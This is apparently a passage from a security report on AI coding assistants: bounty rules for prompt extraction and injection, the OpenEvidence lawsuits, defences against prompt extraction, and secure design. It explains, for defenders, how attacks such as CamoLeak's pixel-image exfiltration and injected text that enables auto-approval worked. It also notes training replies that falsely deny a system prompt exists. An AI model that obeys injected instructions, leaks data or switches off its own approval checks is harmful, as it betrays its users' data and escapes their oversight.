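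The category also affects the reward. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, covers the consumer Copilot and offers $250 to $30,000. Microsoft pays $10,000 to $20,000 for a Critical command injection, depending on the report's quality, and $1,250 to $4,000 for an Important flaw in the category that includes prompt injection. If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays only the highest award.

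The programme normally pays nothing for attempts to leak the system prompt, or for injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Microsoft's programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot has the same two exclusions. An earlier version of its rules, from December 2024, listed prompt leaks under hallucination and referred to a model that "supposedly" leaks its prompt, which suggested that the company doubted the leaks were real. The current rule excludes prompt leaks even if they are real.

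Microsoft doesn't give a specific reason for excluding system prompts, but it says the programme is for flaws with a direct and demonstrable impact on customers' security. A leaked prompt usually exposes only the company's own text.

GitHub has separate rules for its Copilot products, including the command-line program and the coding agent that works on issues. Reports of flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code go to Microsoft, which owns the extension. The table compares Microsoft's and GitHub's rules as of November 2026.

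| What the researcher shows | Microsoft | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Not a vulnerability | The rules don't mention it, but reading model names, versions or policy metadata earns nothing |
| A manipulated answer | No reward if it affects only the attacker | No reward for influence over the output alone |
| Another user's data | Critical or Important if an injection exposes it, depending on whether the victim has to act | May earn a reward |
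| An action the user didn't approve | Critical or Important if it uses the victim's privileges | May earn a reward if the action skips a required confirmation |

GitHub excludes model names and metadata because they don't give access to another customer's data. For manipulated output, it relies on what it calls shared responsibility. In its May 2026 post *Raising the bar*, GitHub argues that users choose which code and issues to trust, and that if an attack needs the victim to give hostile content to an AI tool, the security boundary is "the user's decision to trust that content".

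That fairly describes a developer who downloads a stranger's project and asks an assistant to run it, but it is less convincing when the developer can't see the hostile text. GitHub's rules specifically mention "invisible" injections in issues and files, but still exclude reports that show only their influence on the output. In Khan's attack on the Copilot agent, the agent read different text from what the maintainer had decided to trust.

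GitHub also has a practical reason to be strict. It reports a sharp rise in submissions that show no real security impact, and says some other companies have closed their programmes for the same reason. Anyone can get odd output from a model, so a programme that paid for it would receive an unlimited number of reports.

GitHub's rules for the coding agent are more detailed than they were in May 2026. GitHub treats everything the agent reads as untrusted, and doesn't reward a report that an issue influenced the agent's work inside its own repository. To qualify for a reward, the researcher has to show that the agent reached a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or that its changes got into a protected branch without the required review.

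Khan's attack would probably qualify, since it ran a workflow without the approval that GitHub normally required. Guan's attack on Copilot, for which GitHub paid $500, is harder to classify. The agent seems to have worked within its assigned repository, but it got past a filter GitHub had built to keep secrets from it. GitHub might regard that as bypassing an enforced safety control, which can earn a reward, or as another case of steering the agent.

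GitHub makes similar distinctions for ordinary software. According to GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, the option to switch off a project's wiki is a convenience and not a hard security boundary, so reporting another way to reach the wiki earns no reward. Reporting that an unusual encoding can get a secret past the build log filter also earns no reward, because GitHub didn't design the filter to stop someone who wants to disclose the secret.

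An assistant's own account of a weakness would not be enough for GitHub or Microsoft. GitHub welcomes research done with AI but wants a working demonstration, and it holds the human researcher responsible for checking the output. It closes reports in known ineligible categories as "Not Applicable", which can damage the researcher's standing on HackerOne, the platform that handles the reports. Under Microsoft's guide, a leak of information through a model counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident that the information is accurate. A researcher who sent in only Copilot's statement about the link parameter would therefore have had little basis for a claim, whereas the working link showed a risk to other users.

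### Where the standards differ

OWASP advises against treating the system prompt as a secret, which is close to Microsoft's rule. Mindgard criticised OWASP's advice in its audit of Cline. The advice implies that disclosing the prompt is at most a step towards harm. If an operator has put a database key in its prompt, the remedy is to move the key elsewhere.

Under NIST's taxonomy of attacks, disclosure can more easily count as a harm in itself, because a prompt can be a commercial secret. A company with a valuable prompt is harmed when a competitor reads it, even if its users were never at risk.

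OWASP's and NIST's positions are compatible if OWASP is advising on how to build a secure product and NIST is listing what an attacker might want. They conflict when an operator has to decide how seriously to take a leak that contains no keys or personal data. MITRE ATLAS groups jailbreaking with prompt injection, but that grouping concerns the attacker's method rather than the value of the leaked text, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

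### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence's lawsuits deal directly with prompt extraction, though its assistant answers doctors' questions from medical research and is not a coding tool. On 26 February 2025, it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that the defendants tried dozens of times to extract the company's system prompt, sometimes mixing these attempts with medical questions. It also alleges that Mullie, who lives in Montreal, registered by impersonating a medical professional in Florida and using that person's National Provider Identifier, a number that identifies US healthcare providers. OpenEvidence sued for theft of trade secrets, unauthorised access to a computer, circumvention of copyright protection, breach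 of contract and unfair competition.

OpenEvidence accepts that companies test each other's products, which it compares to a soda maker buying and tasting a competitor's drink. It compares prompt injection to sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

On 16 June 2025, Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which OpenEvidence's assistant replied, in various wordings, that the questions were outside its scope. It says that Mullie is a doctor licensed in Canada, that he has no US identifier, and that he used his real name and email address. It also says that OpenEvidence's own staff had opened Pathway accounts with invalid identifiers.

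These are the two sides' accounts, not a court's findings. On a motion to dismiss, a US judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would support a legal claim. Pathway therefore focused on what the complaint left out. OpenEvidence had described attempts but said the full scope of what Pathway obtained was unclear.

### Is asking a question unauthorised access?

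The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a US anti-hacking law with civil and criminal penalties. Pathway Medical, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), says a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access, and obtained information by doing so.

Pathway argues that courts must read this law narrowly because people can go to prison for violating the same provisions. It cites two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 2016 that court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, and in 2022 it noted that the public parts of websites have no limits on access. A court in Massachusetts may find these decisions persuasive but doesn't have to follow them.

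If Pathway's reading is right, someone who logs in to their own account and only types questions has a strong defence, because the operator gave them access and invited them to type. The operator could argue that permission to use the assistant doesn't include permission to read its system prompt, so extracting the prompt exceeds authorised access. But if the model outputs the prompt in the ordinary chat window, it is difficult to say which barrier the user crossed, since an instruction not to reveal the prompt restricts the model's behaviour rather than the user's access.

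OpenEvidence had a better argument about the identifier. Its full service is for licensed professionals, and using someone else's number to get in looks more like passing a barrier by deception. Pathway replied that anyone could have typed the same questions into the free public version without logging in. OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway came back after receiving a demand to stop, while OpenEvidence was adding blocks. A user who does that is probably in a weaker position than one who was never warned.

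The companies also disputed whether there was any harm. OpenEvidence claimed at least $5,000 in losses from its work to block the accounts. Pathway quoted *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court wrote that the law's definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms", such as corrupted files. Pathway argued that a conversation that changed nothing on OpenEvidence's system caused no such harm.

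A later Ninth Circuit ruling considered who accesses a website when an AI agent does the browsing. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had won a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from visiting its shop for customers. The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that when a user gives the agent a task, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win on its computer-access claims.

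The ruling concerned an agent doing what its user wanted. It is harder to apply to indirect prompt injection, where a stranger's text makes the agent do something the user never asked for. In the Comment and Control attacks, it would seem odd to say that the project's maintainer accessed the stolen keys, because the stranger chose the action and got the result, even though the agent ran the commands.

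### Can a system prompt be a trade secret?

Trade secret law fits prompt extraction better in one respect, because it protects the information itself, not just the computer that holds it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that OpenEvidence used, protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

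Pathway Medical argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a secret. OpenEvidence called its prompt a blueprint and a crown jewel in the complaint, but had not shown the text to the court, even under seal. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes system prompts, so a prompt isn't automatically secret. Its simplest argument was that the law requires someone to acquire, disclose or use a secret, and that someone whose attempt fails has done none of these.

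If the assistant declined every request, as Pathway says, its refusals could help both sides. They would be some evidence that OpenEvidence protected its prompt, but they would also mean that Pathway obtained nothing in that chat. If the assistant had produced some text, the court would have needed the original prompt to tell whether the text was real or made up, because a defendant who received an invented prompt would not have acquired the secret.

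The hardest case is an assistant that reveals its real prompt to anyone who asks cleverly. The law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret. An operator can argue that it told the model to refuse, but a competitor can reply that this was not a reasonable precaution if rewording the question defeated it.

There is also disagreement about whether the questioning is an improper means of getting the information. Companies may generally buy a competitor's product and work out how it was made, which lawyers call reverse engineering. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* presents Pathway's case as lawful reverse engineering through a public interface. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says a court could reach that conclusion or could treat the questioning as a breach of an existing duty. The guide says that allowing the questioning would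 probably lead to more products built on competitors' information. It also suggests operators might respond with stronger defences, which would make extraction harder and strengthen their claim that the prompt is a secret.

### Copyright law and digital locks

OpenEvidence also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, typically by breaking encryption. Pathway Medical replied with a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office. The report, which is an agency's view and not a court ruling, considered whether this prohibition stops researchers from testing AI safeguards. It found that the prohibition does not inhibit the research that supporters had described, to the extent that the research relies on adversarial prompting and fine-tuning. According to Pathway's summary, this is because hostile prompts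 are technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

A court has considered a similar question about website crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. Sookman (2025) reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* that the publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumventing its robots.txt file, which lists the pages the site's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. The court rejected this argument because the file doesn't control access, and compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign.

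An instruction in a system prompt telling the model not to reveal its instructions is arguably the same kind of sign as robots.txt. The comparison isn't exact, because a crawler can ignore robots.txt, whereas a model often obeys its instruction and refuses. An operator that also uses a separate program to block any answer containing the prompt would have a better argument that it controls access.

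### How the lawsuits ended

OpenEvidence had also sued Doximity over similar allegations in June 2025, and in August Doximity announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint against Pathway on 21 August but withdrew the case in October. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the withdrawal was "without prejudice", which means OpenEvidence could bring the claims again. It planned to pursue them in the Doximity case.

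In a third case, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of violating its terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the companies had settled by the end of October 2025.

The Doximity case continued for another year. On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge that they had agreed in principle to settle the lawsuit and a counterclaim (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). A settlement doesn't decide whether prompt extraction is theft, so other operators can't use it as a precedent.

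### Terms of service and safe harbours

A user who hasn't violated the CFAA may still have broken a contract. OpenEvidence claimed that people accept its terms by using the service. Pathway Medical replied that Massachusetts law doesn't enforce online terms that users never had to accept, and that unregistered visitors weren't asked to accept OpenEvidence's. But Mullie had registered an account, so the argument about unregistered visitors doesn't fully rebut the claim against him. Pathway also argued that the conversation had yielded nothing and so had caused no loss for a court to compensate.

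Security researchers face the same uncertainty when they question an assistant that isn't theirs. Some companies reduce it with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows their rules. Microsoft links its Copilot bounty to a legal safe harbour and rules of engagement for testing. It asks researchers to use a personal test account and avoid harming customers' data, privacy or access to the service.

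Researchers should check whether a safe harbour covers work that the bounty excludes. Microsoft's Copilot programme pays no bounty for prompt extraction, but that does not by itself mean Microsoft would sue over it. A safe harbour also waives only the company's own legal claims. The CoSnitch attack took mail from Gmail through Copilot, and Microsoft could not give permission on Google's behalf.

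## Can an assistant be kept from revealing what it knows?

An operator can make its system prompt much harder to copy, but users can still learn a lot about an assistant from its behaviour. The courts have not settled whether an operator can sue over an extracted prompt, so the more practical question is whether extraction can be prevented. In a recent comparison, the simplest defence, telling the model not to disclose the prompt, had almost no effect. The most effective one requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have.

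### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

The operator adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to disclose the prompt. This instruction works only if the model gives it more weight than the user's request.

In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) compared this with several other defences. They paired each of 88 system prompts, for tasks such as maths problems and role-playing, with each of three open models, making 264 combinations. They sent each combination 193 extraction requests from earlier research and used a tool by Zhang and colleagues to pick out the answer most likely to contain the prompt. They counted the prompt as leaked if any sentence in that answer matched the meaning of a sentence in the prompt. They measured usefulness by comparing the model's performance on its normal task with and without a defence.

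| Defence | Prompts protected, out of 264 | Usefulness kept, worst to best case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| An instruction not to disclose the prompt | 11 | 81–102% |
| A fake prompt in front of the real one | 16 | 90–101% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which screens the user's requests | 24 | 100% |
| A filter that blocks answers sharing a short run of text with the prompt | 113 | 5–100% |
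| ProxyPrompt, which replaces the prompt | 250 | 93–101% |

The paper states the totals for the last two defences, and the other counts follow from the leak rates it lists for each task. The instruction protected one more prompt than no defence did.

This test is demanding because the attacker gets 193 attempts and needs only one to work. If a defence stopped 99% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, at least one would still succeed 86% of the time. The test is a sensible measure of the risk from a determined attacker, but it overstates the risk from a curious user who asks once.

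Average test results are also discouraging. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) found in *PromptKeeper* that telling an assistant not to disclose its prompt worked in 18% of cases when an attacker tried to extract it. It never worked when the attacker asked ordinary questions, such as how the assistant could help, and reconstructed the prompt from the replies. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction reduced the quality of prompts extracted from four frontier models by 6.0%, while instructions that described the known types of attack reduced it by 18.4%.

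*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) is more favourable and calls such instructions effective, but it tested them only against requests its researchers wrote by hand. Better wording might also help. *PSM* (2025) describes a program that adds a short protective text to the end of the system prompt and keeps refining it, while checking that the assistant remains useful. The result is still an instruction, which the model may not follow.

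### Training the model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models were vulnerable because they often gave an operator's instructions no more priority than text from users or strangers. The researchers trained a model to rank its instructions by source. OpenAI's current ranking, which Codex uses, puts system instructions first, followed by developer instructions, user instructions and tool output.

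Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, define the ranking precisely. Let B be the set of replies that are still allowed, which at first includes every possible reply. Let C be the set of replies that would satisfy the next source in the ranking. Working down from the system message, the model should update B like this:

new B = B ∩ C, if at least one reply is in both sets

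new B = B, if no reply is in both

An operator may forbid the model to reveal its prompt. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions by answering in Spanish without revealing the prompt. If the user asks for the prompt itself, the instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the user's request.

The hierarchy applies only when instructions conflict, and the questions Varonis's researchers asked Copilot may not have conflicted with any instruction. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could therefore still have answered them.

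Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to protect its system message. They had another model write requests for the message, paired with replies written as if it didn't exist. They also included harmless questions that the model should answer, such as whether it had a browser tool. They counted an extraction as successful if the model's output contained more than half of the distinct words in the system message. By this measure, the training improved the model's defence by 63%.

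The trained model did worse than the comparison model on harmless questions about its system message. Wallace and colleagues chose the questions because they were likely to cause this problem, and they expected no noticeable effect in typical use. But these are ordinary questions for someone trying to find out what an assistant can do.

Some of the training replies were also false. In one, a user asks what the first message in the chat says, and the model replies that the user's message is the first. If a model learns to protect its prompt this way, users can't treat its denial as evidence that it has no hidden instructions.

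Guo and colleagues designed their training to discourage unnecessary refusals. Each task contains an operator's rule, a small program that checks whether a reply follows it, and a gap for a hostile message. An attacking model fills the gap, tests the message on the model in training, and revises it. The model in training earns a reward when its reply passes the check. In some tasks, the password is not confidential under the rule and refusing to reveal it counts as a failure, so the model can't do well just by refusing whenever it sees the word "password".

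They published these results for GPT-5-Mini in March 2026.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance in 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to human testers who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Resistance to attacks from the game TensorTrust, with the rule in the developer's message | 76% | 91% |
| Success on harmless TensorTrust requests | 91% | 90% |
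| Share of chats in which its answer beat that of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The improvement against human testers is large, but almost 12% of their attacks still worked. The drop in chat quality also matters for a product that people use all day. OpenAI tested its own model, and in many of the tests the model only had to protect a single rule or a short secret. The results don't show how often someone could extract a full coding prompt thousands of tokens long.

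Researchers are still looking for better ways to teach models which instructions take priority. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds priority signals inside the model's layers, on the theory that signals given only at the input have limited effect in deeper layers. It mainly addresses prompt injection. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training examples from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions, and runs a program for each instruction to produce the reply that obeys it.

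### Comparing the answer with the prompt

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user gets it. A common version lists every 5-gram in the system prompt, meaning every run of five words or word pieces, and blocks the whole answer if any of them appears in it. Users can't talk the filter out of this because it doesn't follow instructions.

Attackers can get past a filter by having the model express the prompt differently. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, 24 of 88 prompts leaked past the filter on the smallest model and 75 of 88 on the largest. The researchers say this is because larger models are better at following requests to disguise the text. A more capable assistant may therefore need a better filter.

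Matching text isn't enough to catch every leak. In an invented example, a coding assistant's prompt contains the rule "Run commands that only read files without asking the developer for approval." A developer asks when the assistant will check with them first, and it replies that it goes ahead if a command just looks at something. The reply reveals the rule but shares no run of five words with it.

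Another developer gets the same information without asking about rules. During the day, they separately ask whether the assistant will need permission to list a folder, open a file, and delete a file. It says no to the first two and yes to the third. None of these answers reveals much, but together they make the rule fairly obvious. The operator can't reasonably block them, because developers need to know what the assistant will do without asking permission.

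Filters can also block good answers. With the 5-gram filter on, the 8-billion-parameter model kept only 5% of its usefulness on maths problems. The system prompts for those problems contained worked examples, so correct answers probably repeated phrases from them. Coding assistants could have a similar problem, since Claude Code's prompt of almost 7,000 tokens contains nearly as many overlapping runs of five tokens, many of them likely to be ordinary phrases. The operator could set the filter to look for longer runs, but then it would miss shorter pieces of copied text.

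PromptKeeper looks for signs that the prompt has influenced the answer, so it doesn't depend on matching words. The operator first collects answers that the model wrote with the system prompt and answers that it wrote without it. For each answer, the software works out how probable the model finds the text when the prompt is present, averaged over the tokens on a logarithmic scale. This gives a score, M. When a new answer arrives, the software calculates its M and compares the two groups:

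ratio = how common M is among answers written with the prompt / how common M is among answers written without it

A high ratio suggests a leak. The software then discards the answer and has the model write another, using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. The operator chooses how many leaks to tolerate, and Jiang and colleagues set the limit at 5% in the main tests.

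PromptKeeper, a defence against prompt extraction, was tested on 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. On a Llama model, extraction attempts scored an average of 31.0 out of 100 for shared phrases without the defence and 1.2 with it. Answers written without any system prompt scored 0.3. With PromptKeeper, the score for similarity in meaning fell from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as with no system prompt (73.2), so a high score on this measure may be no better than chance.

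PromptKeeper was less effective when attackers worked from answers to ordinary questions. Similarity in meaning fell only from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for answers written without the prompt. Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable, because a system prompt is only useful if it affects the answers. Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how well the answers followed the system prompt, and report that PromptKeeper balanced secrecy and usefulness better than the alternatives they tried. But they tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and PromptKeeper needs the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

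### Checking the whole conversation

A developer who works out a rule over several questions may look harmless at every step. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a tool that looks for patterns across a user's questions.

AdvGuard first checks each question on its own and blocks obvious attempts at extraction. It then compares the remaining questions with earlier ones in the same session and links each to the most similar one, if the two are similar enough. Groups of closely linked questions go to a second model trained to tell repeated probing from ordinary follow-up questions. These steps run before the assistant answers and add about 33 milliseconds per question.

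In tests with multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of harmless traffic. Because most users aren't attackers, false alarms could still outnumber detected attacks. If the same rates applied to 100,000 conversations that included 100 extraction attempts, AdvGuard would flag all 100 attempts and between 1,300 and 3,400 honest conversations. An operator might slow flagged users down or review their conversations instead of blocking them.

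AdvGuard checks only questions, so it can't detect whether the assistant has revealed anything in its answers. It also can't connect questions that an attacker spreads across several accounts or separate sessions. It was trained on attempts to extract the system prompt, so it might not detect a conversation like the one about Copilot's links.

Nayan and colleagues also tested it against two automated attackers that adjusted their requests to the assistant's replies. The attackers recovered an exact copy of the prompt at most 1% of the time, and part of it at most 9% of the time. Tests with adaptive attackers have generally found that good defences can greatly reduce extraction but can't rule it out.

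### Making a stolen prompt useless

An operator can also replace the prompt with something that has the same effect on the model but means nothing to a reader. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) start with a random prompt and a set of sample questions. They have the model answer the questions with the original prompt and with the random one, then adjust the random prompt to reduce the difference between the answers, repeating the process until the answers are similar.

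They first tried this with ordinary text. The new prompts were mostly gibberish, but recognisable words kept appearing. For example, the new version of a prompt that told the model to talk like a pirate still contained the word "pirate". When the researchers pushed the text further towards gibberish, the answers became less like the original answers.

The other version changes the prompt after the model has converted it into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These numbers can take values that don't correspond to any word, so the prompt no longer has an exact written form for the model to copy. Pape and colleagues sent 105 extraction requests to a Llama model with prompts for seven styles of speech. When the pirate prompt was in plain text, about 27 requests on average recovered at least 90% of it. No request recovered that much of the embedded version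 for any of the styles.

The model's answers to the disguised prompts differed from the originals about as much as two sets of answers from the original prompt differed from each other. An attacker with full access to both the model and the hidden numbers could recover fragments such as "pirate accent", but an ordinary user would have neither. Most of these prompts were only about ten tokens long, but the answers also stayed close to the originals when the researchers disguised a longer prompt that had leaked from a real custom chatbot.

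While adjusting the numbers, ProxyPrompt also trains the replacement prompt to produce a decoy, an unrelated message, when someone asks for the instructions. Zhuang and colleagues used "Stop stealing the prompts!" Adding the decoy raised the share of protected prompts from 81% to 95%. The 14 prompts that still leaked were all for classification tasks, and the leaks revealed the general purpose of the task but no detailed instructions.

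The longest prompt in the main experiment had 834 tokens, about an eighth as many as Claude Code's prompt. Coding assistants also have to use exact tool names and often display their tool calls, so a developer could learn the names however well the operator disguised the prompt. An operator can disguise only the sensitive instructions and leave the rest as ordinary text, which might be more practical for a long coding prompt.

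Both methods need access to the model's embeddings. A company that runs an open model can use them, but one that uses another company's model through an API would need the provider's help. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could offer this as a service. They also warn that an operator could use ProxyPrompt to hide harmful instructions from oversight. An outside reviewer can read and object to a leaked text prompt, but could do little with a disguised one.

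These methods protect only the system prompt. They don't remove facts that the model learned in training or can look up with a tool. Disguising Copilot's prompt would have helped against Varonis only if the link parameter was mentioned in it.

### Refusals that give no reasons

An operator could also have the assistant refuse without explaining why. TechRadar notes that Varonis's researchers got clues from Copilot's explanations, and they would not have got those clues from unexplained refusals.

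But honest users need those explanations. Suppose a coding assistant won't install a package and says only that it can't help. The sandbox may have no network access, the developer's employer may have banned the package, or the assistant may have identified it as malicious. Each case calls for a different response. A developer who guesses wrong might switch off the sandbox to install a package the assistant had good reason to reject.

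A refusal can also give information away, even without an explanation. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose prompt contained a secret word limit. They set it to return nothing whenever an answer seemed to leak the prompt. An attacker could estimate the limit by trying different numbers and noting which ones got no answer. PromptKeeper therefore writes a replacement answer instead of refusing. With replacement answers switched on, the assistant responded the same way to right and wrong guesses.

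Replacing answers is risky, especially for coding assistants, because the dummy prompt leaves out the operator's specific instructions, which might include a rule to ask before deleting files. After a false alarm, the developer would get an answer generated without that rule and would not be told. A coding product that used this method would need to enforce such rules outside the prompt.

Operators could instead write explanations in advance that tell users only what they need to know. For example, they could tell users that network access is off for a project and where to turn it on, without describing how the product blocks the connection. In Copilot's case, a normal user needed to know only that they had to send each prompt, not the name and history of a disabled parameter. But operators can prepare explanations only for the refusals they expect. For an unusual question, the model would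 still have to write its own explanation or give none.

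## What protects the system when the assistant does talk?

An operator can design its product so that an attacker gains little from anything the assistant reveals. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed the same idea for military ciphers in 1883. One of his six rules was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it, so only the key has to stay secret. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but replacing the whole cipher means retraining everyone who uses it.

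An AI assistant's passwords and access keys correspond to the cipher's key. Its system prompt, tool list, link formats and approval rules correspond to the cipher itself, and an operator that follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that attackers know all of them. If a disclosed fact is enough for an attack, the flaw is in whatever the fact describes. Copilot's reply about the link parameter, for example, mattered because Microsoft's website still acted on that parameter.

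Keeping a design secret can still slow attackers down, and the principle doesn't require anyone to publish the design. But an operator can't know who has already learned it, and a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key.

### One disclosure, two products

In an invented example, two companies run web-based coding assistants that can read a developer's private projects and fetch web pages. Both websites accept a link parameter that submits a prompt as soon as the page opens, and both assistants mention the parameter to a user who asks why prompts don't send themselves. The user builds a link whose prompt tells the assistant to find an access key in the project and request a web address that contains the key. The products differ only in whether the server requires confirmation before it contacts a new address.

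| Step | Server without confirmation | Server with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer clicks the link | The page submits the attacker's prompt | The page submits the attacker's prompt |
| The model asks for the file with the key | The server supplies it | The server supplies it |
| The model asks to fetch the attacker's address | The server fetches it | The server holds the request and shows the developer the full address |
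| The developer closes the tab | The attacker already has the key | The request expires and nothing leaves |

To enforce confirmation, the server creates a one-time code for that exact address, and the page returns the code only when the developer clicks to approve. The attacker can't include the code in the link, because it doesn't exist when the attacker writes the link. The attacker also can't swap the address after the developer approves it, the way Khan swapped the text of a GitHub issue after approval. However, the server can't verify that a person clicked, so the page must not be able to approve requests automatically.

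Telling the model to ask the developer first would be much weaker, since the attacker's prompt could claim that the developer had already agreed.

The model must also be unable to change the settings that control confirmation. Willison's list of Rehberger's findings from August 2025 includes a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) that let injected text make the assistant edit a settings file and turn on automatic approval. The assistant could then run any command without asking. Amp, another coding assistant, had a similar weakness. It required approval for risky commands but let the assistant edit the file that controlled when approval was needed.

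Confirmation also works only if someone reads the request. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who get constant requests start approving everything, and mentions a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Even careful developers can miss an indirect attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a hijacked coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of downloading the package itself, and leaves the developer to install it when the program won't build.

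An operator therefore has good reason to save confirmation for a few serious actions, such as sending data to a new address. Relying on one general decision made earlier is less convincing. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports an attack that required the victim to approve some actions by mistake. The vendor declined to fix the problem because it expected it to be handled by Workspace Trust, a feature where developers choose whether to trust a folder.

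### Fewer secrets and fewer ways in

An operator can keep credentials out of the prompt by having separate software hold them. To publish a package, for example, the model calls a tool that adds the key to the request. The model never receives the key, so nobody can talk it into revealing the key. This fits OWASP's advice not to treat the system prompt as a secret.

The software should also run on a different machine from the one that runs the model's commands. In the Comment and Control attacks, Copilot's commands got past GitHub's filter by reading secrets from other programs on the same machine. An attacker who never sees the key may still get the model to misuse the tool, so the key should allow only what the task requires.

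Operators should delete features they have disabled. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommends keeping protection mechanisms small because ordinary use doesn't reveal their mistakes. People doing normal work don't try improper routes, so nobody notices when one is open. Few users would ever type an undocumented link parameter, for example, and none of them would complain if its safeguard stopped working. Once the engineers delete the code that reads the parameter, a later change can't accidentally switch it back on.

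Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system refuse any access it hasn't expressly allowed. A website that followed this rule would accept only the link parameters on a short list and ignore all others, including ones its engineers had forgotten.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less where possible. For example, they would replace `find`, a standard command that can run programs on the files it finds, with a tool that only searches.

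Lists of permitted network addresses need similar care. In one case Willison lists, the web version of Codex suggested a set of permitted domains that included one where anyone could rent a server, so an attacker could receive stolen data at a permitted address. He also notes that vendors had not fixed many of the reported flaws after 90 or 120 days. He thinks this was mostly because a fix would have made the product much less useful.

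### How GitHub responded to CamoLeak

GitHub gave up a feature to fix one such flaw. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on Copilot Chat that one of the firm's researchers found in June 2025 and rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Copilot Chat on GitHub's website answers questions about code using the permissions of the person asking. The researcher put instructions in a hidden comment on a pull request. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions, which could tell it to search that user's private projects.

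The researcher then needed a way to get the data out. GitHub's pages load images only from GitHub's addresses, so Copilot couldn't display an image directly from the researcher's server. Outside images go through Camo, a GitHub service that accepts only addresses GitHub has signed. The researcher had GitHub sign one address for every letter and symbol, included the list in the hidden instructions, and asked Copilot to spell out the private text using the matching images. Each image was a single transparent pixel. The order of the requests to the researcher's server revealed the text.

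In tests, the attack exposed the description of an unpatched flaw in a private project and the results of a search for cloud access keys. The attack used GitHub's ordinary features, so stopping Copilot from describing itself would not have prevented it.

GitHub fixed CamoLeak by 14 August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. According to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*, GitHub also blocked the use of Camo to leak user content. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* reports that GitHub had responded to an earlier leak by blocking only images from untrusted domains. That restriction would not have stopped CamoLeak, which sent its requests through a trusted domain.

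Turning off images closed the route no matter which addresses an attacker used. But the researcher had also made Copilot recommend a malicious package and display a link that would leak data if the user clicked it. Neither attack needs images, and Legit Security doesn't report whether GitHub changed anything else to prevent them.

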